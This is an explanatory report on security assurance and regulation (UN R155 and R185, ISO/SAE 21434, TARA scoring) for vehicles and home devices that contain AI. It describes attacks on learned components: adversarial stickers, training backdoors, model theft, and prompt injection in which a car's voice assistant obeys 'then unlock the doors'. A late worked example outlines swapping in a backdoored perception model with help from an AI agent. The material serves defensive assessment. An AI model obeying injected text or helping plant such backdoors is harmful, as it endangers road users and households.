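# Security assurance for vehicles and connected products that contain AI: standards and testing

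## What is security assurance, and what does AI change about it?

Security assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a product resists the attacks it is likely to face. Cars, home cameras, voice assistants and robots all contain networked computers, and an intruder who gains control of one may be able to steer a vehicle or watch a family in its living room. Governments have begun to require evidence of security before such products go on sale. Under UN Regulation No. 155, a carmaker must show how it handles cyber risk to obtain type approval, which is an authority's permission to sell a vehicle model. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for most other connected products. Engineers developed most of the methods for producing this evidence when people wrote every rule that a product's software followed. Many products now also contain machine-learning models,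 whose behaviour comes from training data, and it is unclear how well the older methods work for these models.

### Security and the grounds for believing in it

Security assurance concerns the reasons for believing that a product is secure, which are distinct from whether it is secure and how confident its maker feels. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists six definitions under *Security Assurance*, nearly all of them about grounds for confidence. The most useful is "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. Under that definition, someone has to state a claim, such as "a stranger on the same Wi-Fi network cannot view this camera's video", before anyone can collect evidence for it.

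A neighbouring entry, NIST's *System Assurance*, is stricter, requiring justified confidence that the system works as intended and is free of exploitable vulnerabilities. No amount of testing can prove that a system is free of them, because the next break-in attempt could succeed even after a thousand have failed. NIST's *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022) notes in a footnote that observation can show that a system is insecure but cannot justify declaring an arbitrary system secure.

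NIST's goal is for a system to be "adequately secure". The system must meet a minimum tolerable level of security and, beyond that, be as secure as reasonably practicable, which means that any further improvement would take too much money or time, or reduce performance too much. Writing down requirements and verifying each one is necessary but, according to NIST, not sufficient, because the requirements may have gaps. The maker also has to record the evidence, keep it current, and use it to build an assurance case, a structured argument that experts can examine.

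### Faults, weak performance and attacks

Suppose a car's automatic emergency braking fails to stop for a pedestrian. Three different things may have gone wrong, and each has its own field of engineering.

A memory chip may have failed and corrupted the brake command. Functional safety covers this kind of failure, and the standard for it is ISO 26262. The standard deals with hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, according to the scope statement published by CSA Group, a Canadian standards organisation. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could keep control. Together, the ratings give an integrity level from A to D, or the label "QM" (quality management) where ordinary quality control is enough. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) states that the standard does not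 address nominal performance. Other documents cover how well the system brakes when nothing has broken.

Or every chip may have worked, and the software may have run exactly as its authors intended, but the camera model did not recognise a person in dark clothes at dusk. Engineers call this a problem of the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, whether these lie in the specification or in the performance of the parts. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, work through an example. A hands-off driving feature may engage only on divided highways with clear lane markings, and a perception model judges whether the road qualifies. If the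 model wrongly says yes, the driver lets go of the wheel where the car still needs steering. The functional safety analysis rated the feature QM, since the driver remains responsible throughout. The SOTIF analysis of the same feature found a hazard that could cause severe injuries. (The example is a paper exercise by engineers at the chip company Qualcomm, so it shows that the two analyses can come apart, and nothing about how often they do.)

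The remaining possibility is a security failure, in which somebody caused the problem on purpose, for example by breaking into the car's network and blocking the brake command, or by placing a printed pattern where the camera would see it. ISO excludes cybersecurity threats from its SOTIF standard, and carmakers instead use ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for vehicle cybersecurity engineering. *Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues* (Czekster, 2025) dates that standard to 2021, ten years after the first edition of ISO 26262.

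NIST uses the loss of steering to show how a fault differs from an attack. When the steering fails through a fault, the car departs from what its designers intended, and when an attacker takes control of it, the car departs from what its user intended. The people in the car may not notice any difference, but the two call for very different evidence. Engineers can measure the rates at which chips fail and multiply them together. An attacker looks for the one case in a billion that causes a failure and then produces it every time, so a low failure rate over ordinary driving is weak evidence of security.

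Learned components make SOTIF and security harder to separate, because the weakness that makes a model miss a pedestrian at dusk may also let an attacker hide one at noon. The newest of the safety documents, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers dangerous behaviour caused by insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements, but does not list attacks among the causes. Safety results still matter to security testers, if only because measuring an attack's effect on a model requires knowing how the model performs without the attack.

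### A car and a camera

A modern car with driver assistance senses the road through cameras and radar, and in some models also through lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, divides the processing of these signals into three stages. Perception software turns the raw signals into a list of objects. Planning software works out where the car is, predicts how other road users will move, and chooses a path. In the control stage, electronic control units (ECUs), the small computers that operate a vehicle's functions, issue the commands to steer, accelerate and brake. Each stage relies on the output of the one before it, so a perception error can affect how the car steers, accelerates or brakes.

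An internal network links the ECUs. In most cars, much of this network is still the CAN bus, a 1980s design whose messages carry no proof of who sent them. The infotainment unit, with its screen, Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and mobile connection, usually reaches the network through a gateway that filters traffic. The car also connects to the maker's cloud service, through which a phone app can unlock the doors, and receives over-the-air updates that can replace the software on many of the ECUs.

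A smart home camera is a much smaller system than a vehicle. It consists of an image sensor, one main processor, a Wi-Fi radio, firmware, a cloud service that stores the clips, a phone app and an update channel. It has no ECUs and cannot cause a road accident. But it sits in a private room, costs little, and may stay there for years after its owner has forgotten about it.

Learned models occupy four main places in these products.

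| Place | In the car | In the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Finds vehicles, people, lanes and signs | Tells a person from a pet or a passing car |
| Driving policy | Chooses path and speed, in some designs | None |
| Voice assistant | Answers questions, operates windows, navigation and heating | Present in some models, often running in the cloud |
| Anomaly detector | Flags unusual traffic on the internal network | Flags unusual logins or traffic, usually in the cloud |

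Everything else is conventional electronics, and an attacker who has the owner's cloud password has no need to fool a model.

The car's several sensors would seem to offer some protection, since a false object in the camera image should have no counterpart in the lidar data. Whether they do depends on how the software combines them. In one common scheme, which Khan and colleagues describe, the software projects the box around a lidar object onto the camera image and accepts the two detections as one object if

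overlap area / combined area > τ,

where τ is a threshold that the designers set. An attacker who can produce matching false objects for both sensors satisfies this rule, and the check that was there for safety then vouches for the forgery. Few of the 48 studies examine this step at all.

### What counts as evidence

Evidence about such a product comes in five main forms. In a process audit, an outside auditor examines how the maker works, including who decides that a release is ready and how the maker handles vulnerability reports from outsiders. One audit covers a whole product range, so it reveals little about any particular car. In a design review, engineers go through the product's architecture and code and ask, for instance, whether a compromised infotainment unit could send a brake command. Testing checks the answer in practice, through either a penetration test, which is an authorised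 attempt to break in, or fuzzing, in which a program feeds the product huge numbers of malformed inputs and watches for crashes. In an independent evaluation, a laboratory with no stake in when the product launches repeats some of this work. Finally, the maker monitors products in use after the sale, since new attacks appear long after the tests are over.

None of these is very useful alone. A test result holds only for the version and conditions that the testers chose, and they usually use the design review to decide where to look. This division of labour works well for a gateway or a door lock, but less well for a learned component, which faces attacks that conventional software does not.

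### Attacks on learned components

NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage at which the attacker acts, the attacker's goal, and how much the attacker knows about the model. Four kinds of attack matter most for vehicles and connected products.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model misreads it. In a well-known case, researchers stuck black and white stickers on road signs, and a sign classifier misread them. In the basic form of the attack, the attacker takes an image x and looks for the smallest change δ for which the model's answer becomes a chosen wrong class t:

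minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) = t.

An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate which changes to the pixels push the answer towards t, and repeat this until the answer changes to t. An attacker without the parameters can query the model and learn from its answers, which typically takes fewer than 1,000 queries with recent methods, according to NIST. Another option is to build the attack on a substitute model, since these attacks often work on the original model too. Attacks that use stickers are harder than those that change pixels directly, because stickers have to work from many distances and angles and in changing light. A sticker that fools the model may not work against a complete car on a real road.

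Poisoning happens earlier, during training. NIST traces one form, the backdoor, to a 2017 attack called BadNets, in which researchers added a small patch to some training images and relabelled them as the class they wanted. The model learned to associate the patch with that class. A home camera could be given a similar backdoor if a batch of its training pictures labelled everyone wearing a certain logo as "no person". A burglar wearing that logo could then walk past undetected, and an ordinary accuracy test without the logo would not reveal the problem. Operators of industrial plants often retrain their anomaly detectors on data from daily operation, so an attacker who feeds in false sensor signals while that data is being collected can teach the detector to treat a later attack as normal. A detector that learns from a car fleet's own traffic would be vulnerable in the same way. Poisoning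 is hard to carry out because the attacker needs some control over the training, and the documented real cases that NIST lists (a chatbot, spam filters, a malware service) all involve systems that kept learning from what the public sent them.

In model theft, which researchers call model extraction, an attacker sends a model many inputs and uses its outputs to build a copy. NIST reports that an exact copy is not possible, but one that performs about as well may be enough for the attacker. Researchers have also recovered simple neural networks from the electromagnetic emissions of the hardware that ran them. This method is a bigger concern for a car or a camera than for a model in a data centre, because anyone can buy the product and take it apart. The theft does not directly harm the product's owner, but a copy with known parameters makes it much easier to design adversarial examples for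 every other unit on the road.

Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text given to the model as data contains instructions that it may follow. For example, if a driver asks the voice assistant to read out a new message and the message contains the sentence "then unlock the doors", the assistant may try to unlock them. NIST attributes the problem to models receiving data and instructions through the same channel, and compares it to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Existing defences do not stop every technique, so NIST suggests designing the surrounding system on the assumption that injection will sometimes succeed. In a car, the possible harm then depends on what the assistant has permission to operate. The injected sentence cannot unlock the doors if only the key can.

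### Four difficulties for the evidence

Testers can check a door lock against the rule that it should open for a valid key message and for nothing else. No one can write a rule for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, so a collection of labelled images is used instead. Testers can count mistakes on a sample, but they cannot check conformity to a specification. As a result, people may disagree about whether an attack has succeeded, for example when an owner asks an assistant to "deal with" her messages and it opens the garage because one of them contains an instruction to do so. NIST worries about gaps in written requirements, and the lack of a complete specification makes those gaps wider and harder to see.

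Security failures in AI are harder to trace and repair than those in ordinary software. In ordinary software, testers can usually trace a break-in to a missing check, developers add it, and a repeat of the test confirms the repair. When a model misreads a road sign, the error comes from millions of numerical weights, none of which is wrong on its own. NIST observes that organisations may be unable to audit weights for vulnerabilities in the way they can often audit open-source code. The usual repair is to retrain the model on adversarial examples with the correct labels, but this tends to lower its accuracy on normal inputs and may not help against the next attack. One research team circumvented 13 published defences. Cryptographers can prove some of their methods secure under stated conditions, but NIST finds no comparable proofs for widely used machine-learning algorithms. Some partial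 guarantees do exist. Randomised smoothing, which takes the model's most likely answer over many noisy copies of the input, can certify that no change below a certain total size will alter the result. However, total size is a poor way to describe a physical change such as a sticker on a road sign.

The inputs also make AI models harder to test. A Bluetooth interface accepts messages in a defined format, and a fuzzer can try millions of them overnight. A one-megapixel colour image consists of three million values between 0 and 255, so the number of possible images has more than seven million digits. Nearly all of these images are noise, but an attacker can use noise. More important for a carmaker, the images come from the street. Encryption, passwords and firewalls control who can send data to a product, but not what light enters a lens. Testing a camera model properly therefore requires roads,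 weather, darkness and moving vehicles, which is expensive, and Khan and colleagues list the shortage of real-world testing among the main gaps in the research.

Finally, the model that passed the test may not be the model in the product. When developers patch ordinary software, they can list the changed lines and work out what to retest. Retraining can change every weight at once, and the resistance to attack that testers measured beforehand may be gone. NIST notes that an evaluation captures a model's weaknesses at one moment, and that new attacks or further training can overturn the result. ISO's 2024 specification for AI in vehicles evidently covers this problem, since its contents list includes clauses on periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument and on re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment. Makers also often compress a model to fit a small processor, for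 example by storing its weights as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit numbers. Compression can weaken a model's resistance to adversarial examples, and NIST cites research in which a language model that appeared harmless at full precision became harmful once compressed. Testing the full-precision version therefore cannot replace testing the version that ships.

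## What must a carmaker prove before a vehicle can be sold?

A carmaker that wants to sell a new model in the European Union must satisfy an approval authority that the company manages cyber risk properly and that it did so for this particular model. Both requirements come from *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), which the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) maintains. The regulation, as amended to January 2025, covers cars, vans, lorries, buses, trailers and motorcycles if they contain at least one electronic control unit (ECU).

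The EU has applied the regulation to new types of car, van, lorry and bus since 6 July 2022 and to existing types since 7 July 2024, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guidance page from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority. Both dates are two years later for models built in small series. The agency audits makers under the regulation but lists no dates for Great Britain's own approval scheme.

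### The audit of the company

The carmaker must run a cyber security management system (CSMS), a set of processes for finding, rating and treating risks to its vehicles, testing the result, keeping the risk assessment current, and detecting attacks on vehicles in use. These processes must cover a vehicle type from development through production and until the last vehicle of that type has left the road. The carmaker can choose how to organise the work.

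The audit consists mostly of document review and interviews. The maker submits documents describing its CSMS and a signed declaration that the processes exist, and the Vehicle Certification Agency also interviews the people involved. If the authority is satisfied, it issues a certificate valid for at most three years. It can check again at any time and must withdraw the certificate if the maker no longer meets the requirements. It may then also withdraw the approval of every vehicle type that depends on the certificate.

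Suppliers build much of a modern car, but only the vehicle maker can obtain approval under No. 155. The maker must therefore show how its CSMS deals with suppliers in general, and which supplier-related risks it found in the model being approved. In practice, the maker writes security requirements into its supplier contracts. The Vehicle Certification Agency warns that these may differ between makers, so a firm selling the same camera unit to four carmakers may have to meet four sets of requirements. ISO/SAE 21434 has a clause on dividing security responsibilities between makers and suppliers.

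A supplier may treat its design as a trade secret, but it or the carmaker must still give the authority enough information, in confidence, to make proper checks. Nobody has defined "enough" for a perception model bought from a supplier. For instance, the regulation does not require the results of attacks on the model or a description of its training data.

### The assessment of the vehicle

For the vehicle model itself, the maker must identify the critical elements and carry out what UNECE calls an "exhaustive risk assessment". The assessment must cover each element, how the elements interact, and outside systems such as the maker's servers. Part A of the regulation's Annex 5 lists seven groups of threats, including those to servers, communication channels, update procedures and stored data. Part B lists mitigations for the vehicle, and Part C for everything outside it. The maker must consider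 every threat in Part A "as well as any other relevant risk". It must apply the listed mitigations that fit, and find another where the listed one is irrelevant or too weak.

Annex 5 covers each step of an attack in which someone gets into the infotainment unit through a corrupted entertainment app and tries to send a brake command. The maker must assess the security of the app's software, authenticate it and protect its integrity. It must also follow best practice in system design and integration to guard against an attacker who gets past the gateway. Measures to detect malicious messages on the internal network, such as the forged brake command, "should be considered". This requirement is weaker than the one for messages from other vehicles, whose authenticity the car "shall verify", presumably because the CAN bus lacks authentication.

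Before approval, the maker also has to run "appropriate and sufficient" tests to verify that its security measures work. UNECE does not define "appropriate" or "sufficient". The application includes the outcome of the risk assessment, the mitigations and how they address each risk, the tests and their results, and an account of the supply chain.

For car types first approved before July 2024, the regulation allowed a maker that could not have developed the vehicle under a CSMS to show instead that it had adequately considered security during development. Motorcycle makers have the same option until July 2029.

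### What the authority checks itself

The authority, or a technical service (an inspection body that it appoints), first reviews the documents. It then tests a vehicle, either alone or with the maker. It tests only a sample of the security measures, focusing on the risks that the maker's own assessment rated as high. This test is meant to verify that the maker has implemented the measures it documented. The maker's own tests are the main check on whether those measures are effective.

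Suppose a maker's engineers never considered that hostile text could reach the voice assistant. Their file contains no measure against it, so the authority has nothing to sample when it checks documented measures. The authority must still refuse approval if the risk assessment was not exhaustive, or if the maker tested too little or supplied too little information. But it can notice the omission only if someone there knows about the attack.

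No. 155 also sets no common pass mark, so each authority chooses its own methods and minimum performance levels. It uploads them to a UN database at least 14 days before it first grants an approval under them, and other authorities then have 14 days to comment. If they cannot agree, a UNECE working party decides on a common interpretation that binds them all. Countries that apply the regulation recognise each other's approvals, so without a procedure like this a maker could apply to the most lenient authority.

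### Learned components under No. 155

No. 155 never mentions artificial intelligence or machine learning. It still covers learned components, because the duty to consider any other relevant risk has no exceptions. But Annex 5 gives the maker little help with them, as the comparison below with the main attacks on learned models shows. The matches are loose, and an authority might choose others.

| Attack | Nearest threat in Annex 5 | Mitigation listed there | Why it falls short |
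|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker on a road sign | Interference with sensors | Security controls on systems with remote access | The attacker never connects to the car |
| Backdoor added in training | Software engineered to enable an attack | Best practice in software and hardware development | The annex names no practice for training data |
| Model theft | Extraction of proprietary software | Access control for data and code | Normal outputs may be enough to build a copy |
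| Prompt injection | Information from an untrusted source | Checks that messages are authentic and unaltered | A genuine message can contain the instruction |

UNECE's text does not settle whether the sticker, a piece of tape on a stop sign, is a cyber threat. It defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and a maker could argue that this excludes the tape. An authority could reply that the annex includes a magnet held near a gearbox sensor, which is just as physical, and this reply seems stronger.

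In the annex's entries on falsified driving data, UNECE makes one suggestion relevant to perception, which is to correlate data from different sources to counter attacks on sensors. This helps against crude forgeries, but much less against the matched camera and lidar forgeries that Khan and colleagues describe.

No. 155 also does not specify how developers should find out whether retraining a model has changed its resistance to attack. The maker must notify the authority of any modification that affects the vehicle's technical performance in cybersecurity, and the authority decides whether to assess the vehicle again. But developers may regard a retrained camera model as a routine improvement if its average accuracy is unchanged.

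### Amendments under discussion in 2026

The UN group responsible for No. 155 spent much of 2026 on parts and vehicles that reach the road in unusual ways. One case is a vehicle altered after approval, such as a van that a second company turns into an ambulance. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks UN vehicle rules, would require a new approval for such a change unless clear evidence shows that the original one remains valid. The guidance would treat added electronics and unsuitable connections to the vehicle's interfaces as relevant to security. A companion amendment would exempt equipment with negligible cyber risk from further assessment, along with unmodified household or office equipment that draws only power from the vehicle.

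The other case is the component, where the UK wants makers of electronic sub-assemblies to be able to get their own approval under No. 155, with a separate approval for installing the part in an approved vehicle. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the August 2026 version of its proposal covers only components that connect to power or read data through approved interfaces, so a part that sends commands to the brakes would remain the carmaker's responsibility. In November the Japanese testing laboratory NTSEL was still asking whether the part's maker or the carmaker would need the management certificate for installation.

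France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the UK proposed that the authority granting type approval must also have issued the CSMS certificate, so that one authority assesses both the vehicle and the manufacturer's management system. The industry associations OICA, CLEPA and CLCCR object that several authorities would then have to approve the same management system. They propose letting authorities accept each other's certificates by agreement. The group discussed this in September but did not reach consensus. For now, an authority can assess a vehicle for type approval while relying on a CSMS certificate issued by another authority.

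A separate UN working group covers learned models, which none of these proposals address. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI: Proposal to establish an informal working group*, the group was needed because makers were presenting vehicles in which AI performs safety-critical functions, and approval authorities and their technical services lacked a frame of reference for auditing how those functions had been developed. The group has since compiled literature, definitions and use cases. GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to WP.29* describes the group's reference document as unfinished in June 2026, and the group asked for time until June 2027 to deliver it.

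The Netherlands made a more concrete proposal to that group in October 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) also summarises. Makers would run an AI management system alongside their CSMS, covering data, model development, validation, change control and monitoring. An authority would audit this system. There would be no AI test procedures for individual products, and model updates would not each need a new approval. This would suit makers that update their models often, but assurance would then depend on their own tests being good enough to detect when retraining has weakened a model.

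### The rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, UNECE's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task while switched on. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 has largely the same technical content and also suits countries where carmakers certify their own vehicles.

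Neither Regulation No. 185 nor the Global Technical Regulation is yet a condition of sale everywhere. The United Nations (2026) sent the formal notification of No. 185 on 30 July. The regulation takes effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to enter into force in roughly one month, which was wrong for No. 185. The Global Technical Regulation binds no carmaker until a country writes it into national law.

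Both centre on a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, describes as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The maker first defines which roads, speeds, weather and light the system is meant for. It then identifies the hazards under those conditions and shows how it has reduced them, using evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. The maker has to show that its simulations are credible, and the authority may demand further tests. A safety management system, which auditors inspect much as they inspect a CSMS, governs this work throughout the vehicle's life. After sale, the maker monitors its vehicles, reports safety-relevant events and uses what it learns to update its hazard analysis.

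The draft's requirements for driving itself are broad. It provides that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" but sets no quantitative limits. Japan's representative told the World Forum that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria, according to the session report quoted in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*.

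For security, No. 185 relies mainly on No. 155, which never mentions the AI that drives the car. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, an analysis by a vehicle-security company, describes cybersecurity in the new framework as a responsibility over the whole life cycle, consistent with No. 155 and its sister regulation on software updates. The new rules also require recorded driving data to be protected against tampering. A safety case could include a forged road sign among its hazards, but public accounts of the rules describe no required test that involves an attacker.

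The UK has pointed out another gap between the two regulations. No. 155 requires the carmaker to manage risks from its suppliers, but a company that runs a fleet of robotaxis is the carmaker's customer. If someone breaks into that company's workstations, the cars may receive unauthorised requests that look legitimate. The UK wants to add this risk to Annex 5, and in September the cybersecurity group invited its members to consider a general update of the annex.

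End-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to decision, leave the authority with little to inspect. Japan told the automated-driving group in October 2026 that these systems offer limited visibility into their decisions, are hard to test reproducibly, and make the cause of an accident difficult to find. An investigator might then be unable to tell an attack from an ordinary mistake. Japan proposed listing the problems before considering amendments, so specific requirements are still some time away. A guidance document for applying the new rules as they stand could be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

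### China and the United States

China puts more of its requirements into technical tests. Its mandatory standard GB 44495-2024 has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026 and will extend to already approved types in January 2028. Like No. 155, it requires a management system, but it also sets technical requirements for external connections, communications, software updates and data, with test methods for each. For example, a tester can scan a vehicle for known serious vulnerabilities, and the maker fails if it has not addressed one published in a recognised vulnerability database more than six months earlier. The results of such a scan should be more consistent between laboratories than assessments based on interviews about a company's processes.

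China is taking a similar approach to automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS: Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), China's representative told a UN session in January 2026 that the national rules build on the draft Global Technical Regulation and add more detailed provisions. China published the resulting mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028.

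In the United States, no authority approves a car before sale. The maker certifies that the vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which by law must be specific and objective. None of those standards covers cybersecurity. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) publishes voluntary security best practices, but its main power applies after sale, when the maker must recall cars if a vulnerability amounts to a safety defect. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles in 2015 after two researchers took control of a Jeep over its mobile connection.

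The new UN rules are unlikely to change this soon. The United States helped draft the Global Technical Regulation, and NHTSA invited public comment on it. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to begin a process for incorporating an adopted regulation, and must give its reasons in writing if it decides that it cannot. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not adopt the text. NHTSA is also revising its voluntary guidance on automated driving and is accepting comments until July 2027. None of the fifteen chapters it has suggested has cybersecurity in its title.

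The only binding federal rule on vehicle security concerns the origin of components. The Commerce Department issued it in January 2025. Starting with model year 2027, it bars makers from selling connected passenger cars that contain certain connectivity or automated-driving software from companies tied to China or Russia. Restrictions on connectivity hardware start with model year 2030. The rule addresses the fear that a foreign government could order a supplier to spy on cars or disable them, which no penetration test can rule out. Complying with the rule does not show that the permitted components are hard to attack.

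### Audits against fixed tests

The obvious objection to No. 155 is that it rewards paperwork. A maker with excellent documents and mediocre engineers may do well in an audit, and the authority's own test covers only a sample of the measures in those documents. No. 185 has a related flaw. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that in October 2026 the UK listed requirements in it with no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. The objection about paperwork is strongest for AI. An auditor who knows how companies secure a gateway can tell a serious process from a token one, but an auditor without comparable knowledge of model development can do little more than confirm that the document exists.

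Defenders of audits reply that fixed tests become outdated as attackers adapt. Annex 5, a fixed list inside a process-based regulation, illustrates this. UNECE drafted it in 2020, three years after researchers had demonstrated the BadNets backdoor, and it still contains no entry for poisoned training data. A fixed test would probably become outdated even faster for a learned component than for a gateway. Once an authority published a set of doctored road signs, a maker could train its model on them until it passed, and the model might be no better at handling signs doctored in other ways.

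The reply holds against tests whose content never changes, but authorities can write tests that do change. China's vulnerability scan refers to a growing database, so the test stays current without a change to the requirement. An authority could test perception in a similar way by keeping its attacks secret and replacing them regularly. This would cost money and need specialist staff, and makers would reasonably complain that they could not know in advance what they had to pass.

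The combination of audit and sampled testing in No. 155 seems reasonable for gateways, keys and update servers, which testers have long experience of attacking. For learned components, an audit alone is too weak at present. Authorities can do better without waiting for an amendment, because No. 155 already lets each of them set minimum performance levels, and they can sample risks beyond those the maker rated high. An authority could require makers to report how their camera models perform under physical attack, and then try a few attacks of its own on the test vehicle.

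## How does threat analysis set the level of assurance?

UN Regulation No. 155 requires an exhaustive risk assessment but lets the carmaker choose the method. Carmakers usually choose the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) described in ISO/SAE 21434. No law requires them to follow this standard, although ISO (2021) describes it as increasingly a de facto requirement. Engineers use the TARA to decide which attacks to defend against and to help decide how thoroughly to check each defence. If they underrate an attack in the TARA, they will probably neglect it in later tests too.

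### From an asset to a risk value

The standard illustrates the procedure with a headlamp system. Marques, Villela and colleagues (2026) go through this example step by step in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis*. One ECU sends on and off commands to the lamp's power switch over the CAN bus. A gateway connects this bus to the navigation unit, which has Bluetooth and a mobile connection.

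Engineers begin by listing the assets. ISO/SAE (2021) defines an asset as an object that has value or contributes to value, and each asset has at least one property worth protecting, such as confidentiality, integrity or availability. One asset here is the message that switches the lamp on or off, and the property to protect is its integrity. The engineers then describe a damage scenario, which is the harm to a road user if that property is lost. In this example, the lamp goes out at night and the car hits a tree. The threat scenario is the cause of that harm, which here is someone forging the message.

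The impact rating describes how bad the damage would be. Engineers consider safety, money, vehicle operation and privacy, and rate the impact as severe, major, moderate or negligible. The collision's impact is severe. Engineers also look for attack paths, the sequences of actions that would carry out the threat. In the example, an attacker breaks into the navigation unit over Bluetooth and sends a forged "off" command, which the gateway forwards to the lamp. Engineers rate attack feasibility, the ease of completing such a path, from very low to high. This path's rating in the standard's example is medium. If several paths lead to the same threat, engineers can use the rating of the easiest one.

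Impact and feasibility together give a risk value from 1 to 5. Makers may define their own matrix, but the standard offers this one:

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The forged lamp command has a risk value of 4. An attack that keeps the headlamps on low beam by flooding the bus with messages has moderate impact and low feasibility, so its risk value is 2.

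The maker then decides whether to avoid the risk, reduce it, share it or retain it. To reduce the risk, the maker sets a cybersecurity goal, such as preserving the integrity of the lamp command, and engineers turn this goal into requirements for the gateway and the navigation unit. If the maker shares or retains the risk, it records its reasons, which can become part of the vehicle's cybersecurity case.

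The risk values depend on the method. Marques and colleagues used data from a public catalogue of attack patterns to rate a Bluetooth forgery of the same lamp command, and got a risk value of 3, compared with 4 in the standard.

### Points for the attacker's effort

The standard does not prescribe a way to rate feasibility, but an annex gives three example methods. The simplest is based only on how close the attacker must get. An attack over a network gets a high feasibility rating, and one that requires physical access gets a very low rating. Another method uses part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which software companies use to rate published flaws.

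The most detailed is the attack-potential method, which comes from ISO/IEC 18045, a standard for laboratories that evaluate the security of IT products. Engineers give points for five factors and add them up. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, reproduce the values:

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day (0), 1 week (1), 1 month (4), 6 months (17), longer (19) |
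| Specialist expertise | Layman (0), proficient (3), expert (6), multiple experts (8) |
| Knowledge of the item | Public (0), restricted (3), confidential (7), strictly confidential (11) |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited (0), easy (1), moderate (4), difficult (10) |
| Equipment | Standard (0), specialised (4), bespoke (7), multiple bespoke (9) |

More points mean that an attack takes more effort and is therefore less feasible. A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

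On the scale for elapsed time, an attack that takes up to a month gets 4 points, and one that takes up to six months gets 17. The medium and low feasibility bands are only six and five points wide, so this 13-point difference alone can move an attack path from high feasibility to very low. The rating may therefore depend on whether an engineer estimates three weeks or two months.

### One attack, rated twice

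This illustrative example uses invented ratings. A car's camera ECU contains a perception model that detects pedestrians, and an attacker wants the model to ignore anyone wearing a certain pattern. The attacker buys a used ECU of the same type, gets past the lock that should stop anyone reading its memory, and extracts the model. The attacker then retrains it to ignore people wearing the pattern, finds a way around the check that should reject altered software, and loads the altered model into the target car while it is at a workshop. The asset is the model, the security property at risk is its integrity, and the impact is severe.

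One attacker might be an expert who needs five months, mostly to understand the firmware and defeat the check. Another might be only proficient but have an AI agent that analyses the firmware and writes the necessary tools, so the job takes five days. The attacks are otherwise the same. Both attackers rely on public information and what they can learn from the used ECU, and both need specialised electronics and access to the car in the workshop.

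| Factor | Expert, five months | Proficient attacker with AI agent, five days |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 17 | 1 |
| Specialist expertise | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the item | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **31** | **12** |
| Attack feasibility | Very low | High |
| Risk value at severe impact | 2 | 5 |

The car is identical in both columns, but its risk value rises from 2 to the maximum. The total falls by 19 points, 16 from time and three from expertise. If the proficient attacker still needed five months, the total would be 28 and the feasibility would stay very low. If the agent needed three weeks instead of five days, the total would be 15 and the feasibility would be medium.

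The agent cannot get the attacker into the workshop. If the attacker had to swap the ECU unnoticed in a parked car, the window of opportunity would be rated difficult, and the total with the agent would be 18, or medium. Controls on who can physically reach the unit or load software into it therefore keep more of their value than controls that only make the firmware tedious to understand.

The simplest of the three methods would show none of this. It would give the path a very low feasibility rating for both attackers because the path requires physical access.

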